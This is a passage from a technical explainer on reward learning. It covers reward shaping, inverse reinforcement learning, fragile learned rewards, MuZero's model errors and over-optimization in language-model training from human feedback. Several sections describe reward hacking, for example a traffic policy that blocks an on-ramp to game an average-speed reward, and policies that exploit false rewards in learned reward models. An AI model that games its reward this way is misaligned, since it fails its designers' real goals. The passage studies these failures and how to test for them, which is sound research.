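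Raeth and Ludwig also report gaps between expected and actual losses, but these are weaker evidence about decision calibration. They averaged the absolute gap for each forecast, so errors in opposite directions could not cancel. Even a forecast that gives the true probability therefore has a gap. If the chance of a jam really is 30%, the first driver expects to lose 18 minutes on the bridge but loses either 0 or 60, so the average gap is about 25 minutes.

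The cost comparison has limits too. Raeth and Ludwig made up plausible cost functions instead of taking them from real farmers, used a single year, and judged the two models against different records of the actual weather. Still, it is good evidence that users should compare forecasters on their own decisions. Neither model was trained for the decisions in the study, so it does not test whether such training would have helped.

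### Compared with training on regret

| Approach | What it offers | For whom | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on regret | Low regret, as far as held-out tests confirm it | One decision problem | Outputs may be useless for anything else |
| Decision calibration | Known average cost and no gain from second-guessing | Users with up to $K$ actions | Outcome data for the correction, more as $K$ grows |
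| Omniprediction | Loss close to that of the best model in a class | Every user whose loss is in the family | A more complex predictor, mostly for binary outcomes |
| Constrained omniprediction | The same, with constraints approximately satisfied | Users whose constraints refer to known groups | Accuracy within every group |

All of these guarantees hold only on average, over cases like those in the training data. A hospital can rely on its total expected loss, but it can't promise an individual patient a low loss. Decision calibration also assumes that users base their decisions only on the prediction, so it does not cover a driver who also checks the weather and decides differently on rainy mornings.

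The strength of an omnipredictor's guarantee depends on its comparison class. If no linear model can predict traffic jams, a guarantee to match the best linear model for every driver is weak.

The delivery company's largest obstacle to using this theory is that its predictor outputs a travel time for every road, while most of the theory covers a single event that either happens or doesn't. The company could use the theory now for smaller questions, such as the chance that a delivery will be late. Dispatchers, drivers and customers would each act on that chance at a different threshold. For choosing routes, an accurate predictor or training on several problems remains more practical.

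## Why a reward fitted to one planner can mislead another

So far, each prediction has led to a single decision. A robot takes many actions in a row, and a reward function scores each one. Designers often tune this function, or learn it from data, while watching how one planner behaves in one environment. Such a reward resembles a cost vector trained on regret. It leads that planner to do well in that environment, but it may be far from what the designer wants, and the difference can matter when the planner or the environment changes.

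### From routes to policies

Suppose a robot starts at S and must reach a goal beyond a checkpoint, C. It can go forward or back, and going back from S leaves it where it is. Only reaching the goal gives a reward, which is 4, and doing so ends the episode. The discount, $\gamma$, is 0.9, so a reward loses 10% of its value for every step of delay. Going straight to the goal takes two steps, so the reward is discounted once and is worth $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$.

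A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later times counting less. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be this discounted frequency. A robot that walks back and forth between S and C forever has a frequency of $1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots \approx 5.26$ for going forward from S and $0.9 \times 5.26 \approx 4.74$ for going back from C. If $r$ lists the reward for each state and action, the value of a policy is $r^\top \mu$, just as the cost of a route is $c^\top w$.

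The environment limits which frequencies are possible, because the robot can leave a state only as often as it enters it:

$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a') = \nu_0(s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Here $P(s \mid s',a')$ is the probability that action $a'$ in state $s'$ leads to $s$, and $\nu_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The equations are linear constraints of the form $A\mu = b$, so finding the best policy is a linear program. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) uses this formulation to study which rewards one can infer from an expert's behavior.

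| Choosing a route | Choosing a policy |
|---|---|
| Cost vector | Reward for each state and action, with the opposite sign |
| Solver | Planner, or an algorithm that trains a policy |
| Feasible region | Achievable state-action frequencies |
| Flow balance at each junction | Discounted flow balance at each state |
| Shift by $A^\top v$ | Reward shaping |
| All-zero prediction | Reward of zero everywhere |

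Closing a road only removes decisions, but changing the dynamics (the rules for what each action leads to) also changes the matrix $A$, which contains the transition probabilities. A shift that was harmless under the old dynamics can therefore affect decisions under the new ones.

### Shaping and new dynamics

With these constraints, adding $A^\top v$ to the reward means adding

$$v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

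to the reward for action $a$ in state $s$. As with the potentials in the road network, these changes cancel over a whole run, except for $v$ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The shift therefore changes no comparison between policies under the given dynamics, even between two bad ones.

In the robot's world, let $v$ be $-10/9$ at C and zero elsewhere. The reward is now 1 for going forward from S, 2.89 instead of 4 for going from C to the goal, and $-1.11$ for going back from C. The direct path is still worth $1 + 0.9 \times 2.89 = 3.6$, and walking back and forth forever is still worth 0.

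Now suppose the door between S and C jams, so that going forward from S leaves the robot at S. A side door to C, previously locked, is now open. If the designer stored the shaped reward as a table of states and actions, going forward from S still gives a reward of 1. Pushing against the jammed door forever gives a discounted total of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, while using the side door gives only 2.6. The robot therefore keeps pushing, whereas with the original reward it would have used the side door.

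The remedy is to attach the extra reward to the state that the robot actually reaches:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ is $-v$. Pushing against the jammed door now earns no bonus, and the side door earns 1. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this form to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. That paper proved that it preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics, and that no other kind of addition is safe for someone who doesn't know the dynamics. The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, because no later step would cancel it.

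Even adding the same number to every reward can change which policy is best when episodes end. With an extra 0.5 per step, going straight to the goal is worth 4.55, but never finishing is worth 5. As with the driver who could stay at home, the shift is harmless only if every policy receives it equally often.

### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behavior. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward, even when the data is unlimited.

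| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| The optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly those actions optimal |
| Choices of an expert whose costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones | Shaping, and how the reward is divided among possible next states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps |
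| Noisy comparisons of any fragments, even single steps | Rewards for impossible steps |

Optimal actions give the least information because they show only which normal cone contains the cost vector. Noisy choices reveal more because the frequency of mistakes indicates how far apart the options are in value. In the usual model of comparisons, a person who prefers one run to another 73% of the time values it 1 unit more, and one who prefers it 88% of the time values it 2 units more. A person who never made mistakes would reveal only the order. The estimated size of each gap therefore depends on the noise model being right.

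The ambiguity in the second row of the table is a problem for transfer. Suppose pressing a button leads to a red or a green room with equal probability. Rewards of 100 for red and $-100$ for green have the same average as no reward for either, so we cannot tell them apart from the expert's choices. If the button later leads to the red room 60% of the time, the first average rises to 20 while the second stays at 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a reward depends on the next state, this ambiguity means the average reward could have any value for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed. The problem disappears if the true reward depends only on the state and action, but the shaping problem with the jammed door remains.

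Within the original environment, most of these ambiguities don't affect the optimal policy. The exception is the ambiguity left by noiseless comparisons, which can affect it when outcomes are random. For example, knowing that red is better than grey and grey is better than green doesn't tell us whether a gamble between red and green is better than grey.

Safety constraints can also make a learned reward misleading. Suppose a robot must keep its average time on a busy road below a limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, if the problem has enough curvature to give a single best policy, that policy is also best without the limit under a modified reward that subtracts a fixed penalty for each unit of time on the road. Someone who ignores the limit when learning from the robot's behavior may recover this modified reward. If the limit is later lifted, the penalty should disappear, but the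 learned reward still includes it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward is guaranteed to transfer to new dynamics and constraints only if it matches the true one up to a constant.

### Learning a reward that transfers

Fu and colleagues remove the shaping ambiguity by restricting the reward to depend only on the current state. Their method, AIRL, trains a network to distinguish the expert's actions from those of a policy, while the policy learns to imitate the expert. The network's score has the form

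$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

so $h$ can absorb the shaping and leave the reward in $g$. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected, a state-only reward that explains the expert's behavior equals the true one up to a constant.

In one of their tests, the expert was a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forward. They then disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130. Another inverse method scored about $-44$, and copying the old policy scored $-59$. Training on the true reward scored 316, so the learned reward transferred but fell well short of the true one. The restriction also rules out any reward that depends on the action, such as a penalty for using fuel.

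Another option is to observe the expert under several dynamics, which serves the same purpose as training a cost predictor on several problems. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a method for choosing which dynamics to use. The learner first observes the expert under each available dynamics, then requests more demonstrations under whichever would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. The method needed as few as a fifth of the demonstrations other methods did to learn an equally transferable reward.

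### A bonus that only a weak planner needs

New dynamics are not the only risk. The same reward in the same environment can also fail with a different planner.

Suppose the robot's planner looks only one step ahead. Neither move from S earns a reward, so the robot moves at random until it reaches the checkpoint C, which is one step from the goal. The designer then adds a bonus of 1 for reaching C. Now the robot goes straight to C, where moving to the goal earns 4 and going back earns 0, so it continues to the goal. Measured by the original reward, its average value rises from about 3.27 to 3.6.

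The designer then installs a far-sighted planner. At C, the goal is worth 4, but stepping back and returning forever is worth

$$0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots = \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.81} \approx 4.74.$$

The robot never goes to the goal, so its true value falls to 0. With the original reward, this planner would have gone straight there.

This can happen even with a planner that looks only three steps ahead. It can plan to step back, return and then take the goal, for $0.9 + 0.81 \times 4 = 4.14$. If it replans after every step, it makes the same plan each time it returns to C, so it keeps collecting the bonus and never takes the goal.

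Any bonus below about 0.84 would have avoided the loop at this discount. But the one-step planner behaves the same with a bonus of 0.5 as with a bonus of 1, so watching it gives the designer no reason to choose the smaller one. Even a bonus of 0.5 fails if the discount rises to 0.95, because the loop is then worth 4.87 and the far-sighted robot again prefers it to the goal.

The shaped reward from earlier guides both planners correctly. It also gives 1 for reaching C, but it subtracts 1.11 for leaving, so repeated visits add nothing overall. A designer can therefore write a hint for a weak planner as a potential. Making the reward depend only on the state would not have helped, because a bonus for being at C already depends only on the state. The theorem about state-only rewards assumes that the reward explains the behavior of an expert who plans well, not of a planner that looks one step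 ahead.

### When the agent needs the wrong reward

A weak planner can do better with a reward that differs from the designer's goal, just as a biased route planner can do better with wrong travel times. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in a small grid where a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird's own reward combines eating with a bonus for actions it hasn't taken recently in its current location.

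Sorg and colleagues optimized the two weights separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9 steps. The bonus made no difference at depth 0, where the bird acts at random, or at depths of 8 or more, where it can see any worm. At the depths in between, it helped considerably. At some depths, the tuned reward did at least as well as planning two steps further with the designer's reward.

In a second experiment, the bird could plan ahead without limit but could not see a worm until reaching it. With a reward for eating alone, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far fewer than it would have eaten by moving at random. With the tuned reward, it ate one every 13 steps, compared with one every 9 for an agent that kept track of where the worm might be. The tuned reward gave up to 0.99 for an action the bird had not taken recently and only 0.15 for eating. A better-informed agent with the same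 reward might keep moving through the corridors when it could go directly to the food. Sorg and colleagues did not test this, since they tuned each reward for the agent that would use it.

One experiment moved rewards between environments while keeping the agent the same. The agent's internal model was unreliable in a dark room in one environment and on a square with a strong fan in the other. The tuned rewards encouraged the agent to avoid places that it predicted badly. In the windy environment, the agent ate 0.078 worms per step with the reward tuned for the dark room, 0.081 with the reward tuned for the windy environment, and 0.034 when rewarded only for eating. A reward that compensates for a limitation can therefore transfer well if the agent keeps that limitation and the new environment exposes it in a similar way.

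### Reading a designed reward as evidence

The designer can also have limited foresight. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but forgets that it might encounter lava. They propose that the robot treat the reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. This evidence applies to the environment the designer had in mind.

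Let $\tilde r$ be the designed reward, $r$ a candidate for the true one and $M$ the training environment. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde r \mid r, M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, V_r(\tilde r, M)\big),$$

where $V_r(\tilde r, M)$ is the average true reward that a planner earns in $M$ when it maximizes $\tilde r$, and $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate $r$. If $M$ contains no lava, a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behavior there, so the designer's choice can't tell them apart.

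The robot samples several plausible rewards and chooses the path with the best worst-case result across them. In a simulated test with 5% lava, this method avoided lava much more reliably than a planner that optimized the designed reward as written. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings in training but different readings on lava, and the robot headed for a target that both sensors recognized. The method did less well when the designer's reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which could misclassify lava as a target.

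A robot that is cautious about everything unfamiliar avoids pleasant surprises as well as dangerous ones. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a different constant to each candidate reward can change which one looks worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring each reward relative to typical behavior in training. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the approach to designers who write a separate reward for each of several environments. Combining these rewards as separate pieces of evidence made the designers' work easier and improved the robot's performance.

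The inference depends on knowing which planner the designer had in mind, and the checkpoint bonus shows how much. Suppose the designer wants either the goal alone or the goal plus 1 for every visit to C, and both are equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that the designer could have produced only two behaviors, going straight to the goal or looping, and that $\beta$ is 1. These are the values from S:

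| What the designer wants | Going straight | Looping |
|---|---|---|
| Goal alone | 3.6 | 0 |
| Goal and visits to C | 4.6 | 5.26 |

If the robot knows that the designer tuned the bonus on a one-step planner, the formula favors "goal alone" by nearly 3 to 1, and the robot infers that the designer wanted it to go straight. If the robot assumes a far-sighted planner, the formula favors "goal and visits to C" by about 25 to 1, and the robot infers that the designer wanted it to loop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects a nearly optimal planner, so their method would wrongly infer looping from a bonus tuned on a one-step planner.

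### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

Learning from demonstrations involves the same risk. Skalse and colleagues explain that an inverse method infers a reward by inverting a model of how the expert plans. Suppose a person can take a snack worth 1 now or walk past it to a meal worth 4 on the next step. She considers only the immediate reward, so she takes the snack. A learner that assumes she plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the meal is worth less than $1/0.9$, or about 1.11. A good planner with that reward will also take the snack and lose $0.9 \times 4 - 1 = 2.6$ in discounted value. More demonstrations of the same choice would make the learner more confident in its wrong conclusion.

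If the learner assumes too much or too little noise in an expert's choices, it gets the scale of the reward wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends its guarantees to experts who don't fit the assumed model, with an additional error proportional to how far they fall short of optimal behavior. This error is small for a nearly optimal expert but large for the person who loses 2.6 out of 3.6 by taking the snack.

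Skalse and colleagues analyse what each data source leaves undetermined about the reward, assuming that the learner's model of the expert is correct. They note that people are rarely perfectly optimal or noisy in exactly the assumed way, and leave a formal study of such errors to future work. A learner with a wrong model of the expert can rule out the true reward.

### Where the analogy breaks down

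The comparison with decision-trained costs works best for rewards that someone tuned until a planner behaved well. Many reward models instead learn to predict people's choices between pairs of behaviors. Their training loss measures how well they predict those choices, not regret, so training can correct the gap in reward between two bad behaviors even if a planner would never choose either. Unlimited comparisons of every kind of behavior fragment, with the right noise model, would determine the reward for every possible step.

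The comparisons usually come from a policy's behavior during training. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that earns reward by staying in the inner of two rooms. Once the policy has learned to stay there, few comparisons involve the outer room. The data then barely constrain the learned reward in the outer room, and a neural network may assign a high value there by accident. The first policy can still behave well because it rarely enters the outer room, but a new policy trained from scratch may find the false reward.

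This type of error has a different remedy from an invariance. A few comparisons involving the outer room would reveal the false reward, whereas repeating the same decision problem can never reveal a shift that does not affect regret. A designer who finds a bad reward should therefore check whether the training data covered the states where it fails before blaming the loss.

Even training on the true reward values does not prevent such errors. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network by regression to predict the reward in a small grid, where an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block. The agent hides the block when it covers it, and the network learned to output about 1 whenever no goal was visible. This rule was accurate on the training data, but when the researchers removed the goal from an image by hand, the network still gave a reward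 of about 1.

An invariance can also make such a mistake harmless. In a version of the grid with two goals, where one stays visible when the agent covers the other, the network gave about 0 at a goal and slightly negative values elsewhere, instead of 1 and 0. Reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one, and a policy trained on these values did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that the mistake would no longer be harmless if the grid had an object that deleted every goal block, because the agent would learn to seek it out.

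The checks for cost predictors are also harder to apply to rewards. A delivery company can eventually time every route and compare its predictions with the measured times. Designers usually learn a reward because they cannot write down the true one, so they have no correct values to use in a regression. They can still ask people to judge new behavior, including behavior that the first policy never produced.

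## Testing a learned reward with a new or stronger policy

A learned reward usually comes with a policy that was trained alongside it. That policy's good behavior is weak evidence about the final reward, because the policy learned from many versions of the reward, and the last one only had to keep an already competent policy performing well. Someone who wants to use the final reward with a different algorithm or a larger network needs to know whether it can train a policy from scratch.

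### The relearning test

McKinney and colleagues check this with a relearning test, which follows a short experiment on Atari games that Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018:

1. Train a reward model and a first policy together. The policy acts, a labeler compares pairs of short clips, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward.
2. Freeze the final reward model.
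3. Train a new policy on it, starting from random weights.
4. Score both policies by the true reward.
5. Repeat with several new policies for each reward model, and with several reward models.

The fourth step was possible because their labeler was a program that used the true reward.

In one experiment, a simulated robot called HalfCheetah earned reward for running forward. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons. McKinney and colleagues varied how much the first policy practiced between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. More practice raised the first policy's return but lowered the return of the new policies. Anyone who had chosen a reward by the first policy's performance would have picked one of the worst for training new policies. (Five policies that share a reward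 are not independent, so the evidence is closer to ten observations per setting than to fifty.)

McKinney and colleagues think this happens because a well-practiced policy produces mostly good running, so the comparisons contain few clips of bad or mediocre running. The reward model then overfits to good running and guides an untrained policy poorly. Consistent with this, the clips were concentrated at high true rewards with 8 million steps but covered the whole range with 1 million. However, they did not test the explanation directly, for example by adding clips of bad running to the larger runs. The effect also did not appear in a simple 10-by-10 grid, where extra practice eventually moved the learned reward further from the true one without harming new policies.

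### False rewards in the outer room

The cause is easier to see in the two-room world described earlier, where few comparisons cover the outer room. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the first policy, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first. The first policies performed about the same with either reward, so watching them would not have revealed the difference.

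Averaging helps because networks that fit the same data tend to disagree where they have no data. Suppose staying in the inner room earns 1 per step, and a network's output in each of 200 outer cells is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. If the cells are independent, there is about a 99% chance that at least one output exceeds 1, and a good optimizer will find that cell. Averaging five independent networks lowers the standard deviation to 0.22 and that chance to less than 0.1%. Real networks share data and architecture, so their errors overlap and averaging helps less, and it does not reduce an error that all five share.

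### Wrong outputs that still train useful policies

Looking at the reward's outputs is no substitute for training on them. The grid experiments by Michaud and colleagues already included a reward with wrong values that trained a good policy. They found something similar in two Atari games, where they fitted reward networks to the true reward on recordings of an expert policy. In Seaquest, the network mainly watched the score display. When they removed the display, its outputs became very noisy, while the outputs of the Breakout network hardly changed. They then trained new policies in both versions of each game:

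| Game | Return, true reward | Return, learned reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 259 | 90 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The policy trained on the noisy Seaquest reward still did better than random play, and its return was closer to that of a policy trained on the true reward than in any other row. The Breakout reward, which looked unaffected, did worst. Some of these differences may be due to chance, and hiding the score also changes what the policy can see. Still, none of the learned rewards led to returns close to those from the true reward, even though the networks had trained on correct reward values.

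### A repaired reward under longer training

If a hand-written reward is mostly right, it may be enough to correct the parts that a policy exploits. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction $g$ to the designer's reward. In each round they train a policy on the corrected reward, compare its runs with those of a reference policy, and refit $g$ to all the comparisons so far. One penalty keeps the correction small for runs in pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. Another keeps it small for the preferred run in each pair that the original reward ranked wrongly, so that the correction mostly lowers the other run's score instead of raising the preferred run's.

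The tests of reward repair used simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid. The designer's traffic reward, for example, was the average speed of all cars, and the policy learned to block an on-ramp so that slower cars could not join the highway. Repairing the reward generally led to better policies, with fewer comparisons, than learning one from scratch.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran the relearning test on the first three problems. New policies with new random seeds did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. When training continued for more steps than the repair had used, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic problems but eventually got worse in the insulin problem. They therefore advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair.

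That advice is sensible, but following it shows only that the reward works at one level of optimization. A policy trained for a fixed number of steps is not the best policy for its reward, and the comparisons cover only what such policies did. The theorem instead guarantees that the best policy, once it stops changing between rounds, does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof also needs noiseless comparisons of every possible pair of runs from the two policies, which a real project won't have.

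### MuZero's learned model

Stronger search can also exploit errors in a learned model of the environment. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and Atari games, plans with such a model. The model learns to predict rewards, values and MuZero's own choices of action, but not what the screen will look like. It resembles a decision-trained predictor because it only has to be right about what matters for decisions.

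He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's learned model is also accurate about decisions MuZero does not make. They trained 30 agents on each of two control problems, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. For sampled states, they compared the true total reward of every short sequence of actions with the model's prediction. The error was larger for sequences MuZero was less likely to choose. In the two control problems, models saved early in training also made large errors when predicting the value of policies the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search cannot identify a better policy if the model undervalues it.

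They then let the search explore freely, without guidance from MuZero's policy network. With the learned model, this failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked only partly in Cart Pole. Normally the policy network prevents most of the harm. The search picks the action with the highest sum of estimated value and an exploration bonus,

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)},$$

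where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the policy network gives to the action, $N$ the number of simulations so far, $N(a)$ the number that tried this action, and $c$ a factor of about 1.25. After 100 simulations, an untried action with a probability of 1% has a bonus of about 0.13. If all of four actions had equal probability, it would be about 3.1. The search therefore mostly follows actions that MuZero often takes, for which the model is more accurate.

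This protection weakens as the search gets longer. After 10,000 simulations the bonus for the same untried action is more than ten times as large, partly because $c$ also grows. Another drawback is that even with guidance, planning with the learned model improved only slightly on the policy network in the two control problems and not at all in Breakout.

### Low error and high regret

Training a language model on human feedback follows similar steps. The language model is the policy, and people compare its responses. If training goes too far, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses, as people judge it, stalls or falls. This problem is called over-optimization. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the standard experimental setup for studying it, in which a large reward model stands in for the human judges.

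A short argument shows why a small error on the labeled responses does not prevent this. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error on responses from the original policy. Suppose that neither the trained policy nor the best policy makes any response more than $W$ times as likely as the original policy did. The average error on either policy's responses is then at most $W\varepsilon$. If the trained policy has the highest score available, its regret is at most

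$$2W\varepsilon.$$

The factor $W$ plays the same role here as the diameter of the feasible region did for cost vectors. Suppose the original policy gives a certain response one time in 1,000, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points but is otherwise exact. The average error under the original policy is only 0.01. A policy that always gives this response has $W = 1{,}000$ and can lose almost 10 points.

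More labels of the same kind may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that when a reward model is too simple to match human judgment everywhere, even unlimited labels only produce the best fit for the original policy's responses, which is generally not the best fit for a later policy's responses. Fluri and colleagues give the same warning in the title of a 2025 paper, "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret".

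### The best reward model depends on the policy

Benchmarks usually rank reward models by how often they pick the better response from a fixed set. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark scores with results from two uses of the reward. One was best-of-16, in which a language model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores and best-of-16 results had a correlation of 0.87.

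The second use was reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm. They trained the same language model, Tulu 3 8B, separately with each of 17 reward models. The table leaves out three that scored badly on the benchmark. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
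| Nine built on Tulu, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, with other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models scored best on the benchmark and in best-of-16 but gave the worst results after PPO. Tulu scored 54.1 before PPO, so training with them barely improved it. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference to the results after PPO. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own language model instead of using the finished reward model.

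They trained only one language model, so they did not show that the Llama-based rewards would have worked better for a Llama policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) has the same limit. It deliberately compares reward models using a single small policy of 0.5 billion parameters, so its ranking may not hold for a larger policy.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used each of four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 language models. Which reward model worked best depended on the language model.

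Razin and colleagues trace part of this to the variance of the reward, which measures how much the scores differ among responses that the policy is likely to give. Suppose a policy gives a weak answer half the time and a better one the other half. One reward model scores them 0 and 1, a variance of 0.25. Another scores them 0 and 0.1, a variance of 0.0025, and has large gaps only between responses that this policy almost never gives. Both models rank the two answers correctly, so they are equally good for choosing between them. But training follows a gradient, and a small gap gives a small gradient. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power of $-1/3$. That lower bound is about 4.6 times as high for the second reward model. The second model might still be the better choice for a policy that often gives the responses it scores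 far apart.

In the main experiment, a perfectly accurate reward model with artificially small gaps between its scores improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. A learned reward worked better than the true reward during the first couple of passes through the data, but with longer training the gains from learned rewards leveled off sooner and sometimes reversed. High variance is not enough either. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the true reward as much as others did.

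All these language-model experiments used policies with at most 8 billion parameters, so the effects may be larger or smaller in today's leading models.

### What each remedy restores

| Remedy | What it restores | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| New labels on the new policy's behavior | Accuracy where that policy now goes | Errors in places it reaches later |
| Reweighting the old labels | A better fit to old cases that the new policy favors | Behavior missing from the old data |
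| Ensemble | Protection from high rewards that only some members give | Errors that the members share |
| Limit on departure from the original policy | Nothing in the reward itself, but the policy stays where the reward is more accurate | The false rewards, for anyone who loosens the limit |

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between the policy's own responses and comparisons from an existing dataset. The reward model trained only on the existing dataset was 58.7% accurate on the policy's responses and 76.2% accurate on the existing dataset. Training only on comparisons of the policy's responses changed these figures to 66.0% and 63.0%. A mixture with three quarters from the policy gave 65.6% and 73.2%, keeping most of the gain on the policy's responses while losing only 3 points on the existing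 dataset. The old data are worth keeping for a reward that has to train policies from scratch.

Reweighting the old comparisons requires no new labels. Ackermann and colleagues multiply the loss on each comparison by how much more likely the current policy is to produce that pair of responses than the policy that generated it. If the current policy is three times as likely to write each response, the pair gets a weight of 9. They then refit the reward model, train the policy further and repeat. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, a large reward model scored the resulting summaries above the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO.

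However, most of that gain may come from a change other than reweighting. The weights vary wildly, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 9 into 1.002 and a weight of a million into 1.014. Their method also penalizes distance from the previous round's policy, rather than from the original policy as ordinary training does. In a test with one random seed, that change alone raised the rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

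The usual limit on a new policy is a penalty on its KL divergence from the old one, which measures how far apart their probabilities are. With a penalty weight of $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the old policy gives a bad response one time in a million, and the reward model scores it 5 points above everything else. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy gives it about 2% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, that rises to 99.8%. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so $\beta$ has to be reset whenever the scale of the reward changes. A weak optimizer might never find such a rare response under either setting, so a limit that worked for it may not be enough for a stronger one.

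How well it works to keep a policy close to a reference policy also depends on the quality of the reference. In experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, keeping the policy close to a mediocre reference did worse than repairing the reward with comparisons to that same reference.

### A test plan for a stronger optimizer

Relearning with the old algorithm is not a sufficient test for a new one. In the earlier example of the checkpoint bonus, every new copy of the one-step planner would have passed, and only a planner that looked further ahead would have found the loop. A team that wants to replace its optimizer can test the reward in this order:

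1. Choose the measure of success and the lowest acceptable result before training. The measure must not be the learned reward. If no true reward exists, people should compare the new policy's behavior with the old policy's without knowing which is which.
2. Freeze the reward model and any rescaling of its outputs. Train several policies from scratch with the old optimizer.
3. Check the new optimizer on a similar task with a known reward, so that a poor result later is not simply due to a badly tuned algorithm.
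4. Train several policies with the new optimizer and the frozen reward. Start with the old amount of training, then continue to two, four and eight times as much, saving the policy at each point.
5. At each point, record the learned reward and the independent measure. Have people also look at the behavior with the highest learned reward, since false rewards are most likely to show up there.
6. Collect new comparisons of the new policy's behavior, and measure how often the reward model agrees with them and how much its scores vary.

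| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| New policies fail even with the old optimizer | Too few labels on bad or unfamiliar behavior | Label clips from early training, try an ensemble |
| Only the new optimizer fails, from the start | It finds false rewards that the old one missed | Label its highest-scoring behavior and refit the reward |
| Results improve, then fall with longer training | Over-optimization | Go back to the best saved policy, label its behavior and refit |
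| The learned reward hardly rises | Scores vary too little for this policy | Fit a reward model to this policy's own responses |

After any refit, the team should repeat the test with new random seeds and new judgments, because the comparisons used to refit the reward can't also show that the refit worked. Until a new policy passes, the old one can stay in use, since its behavior doesn't depend on whether the frozen reward can be used to train another.
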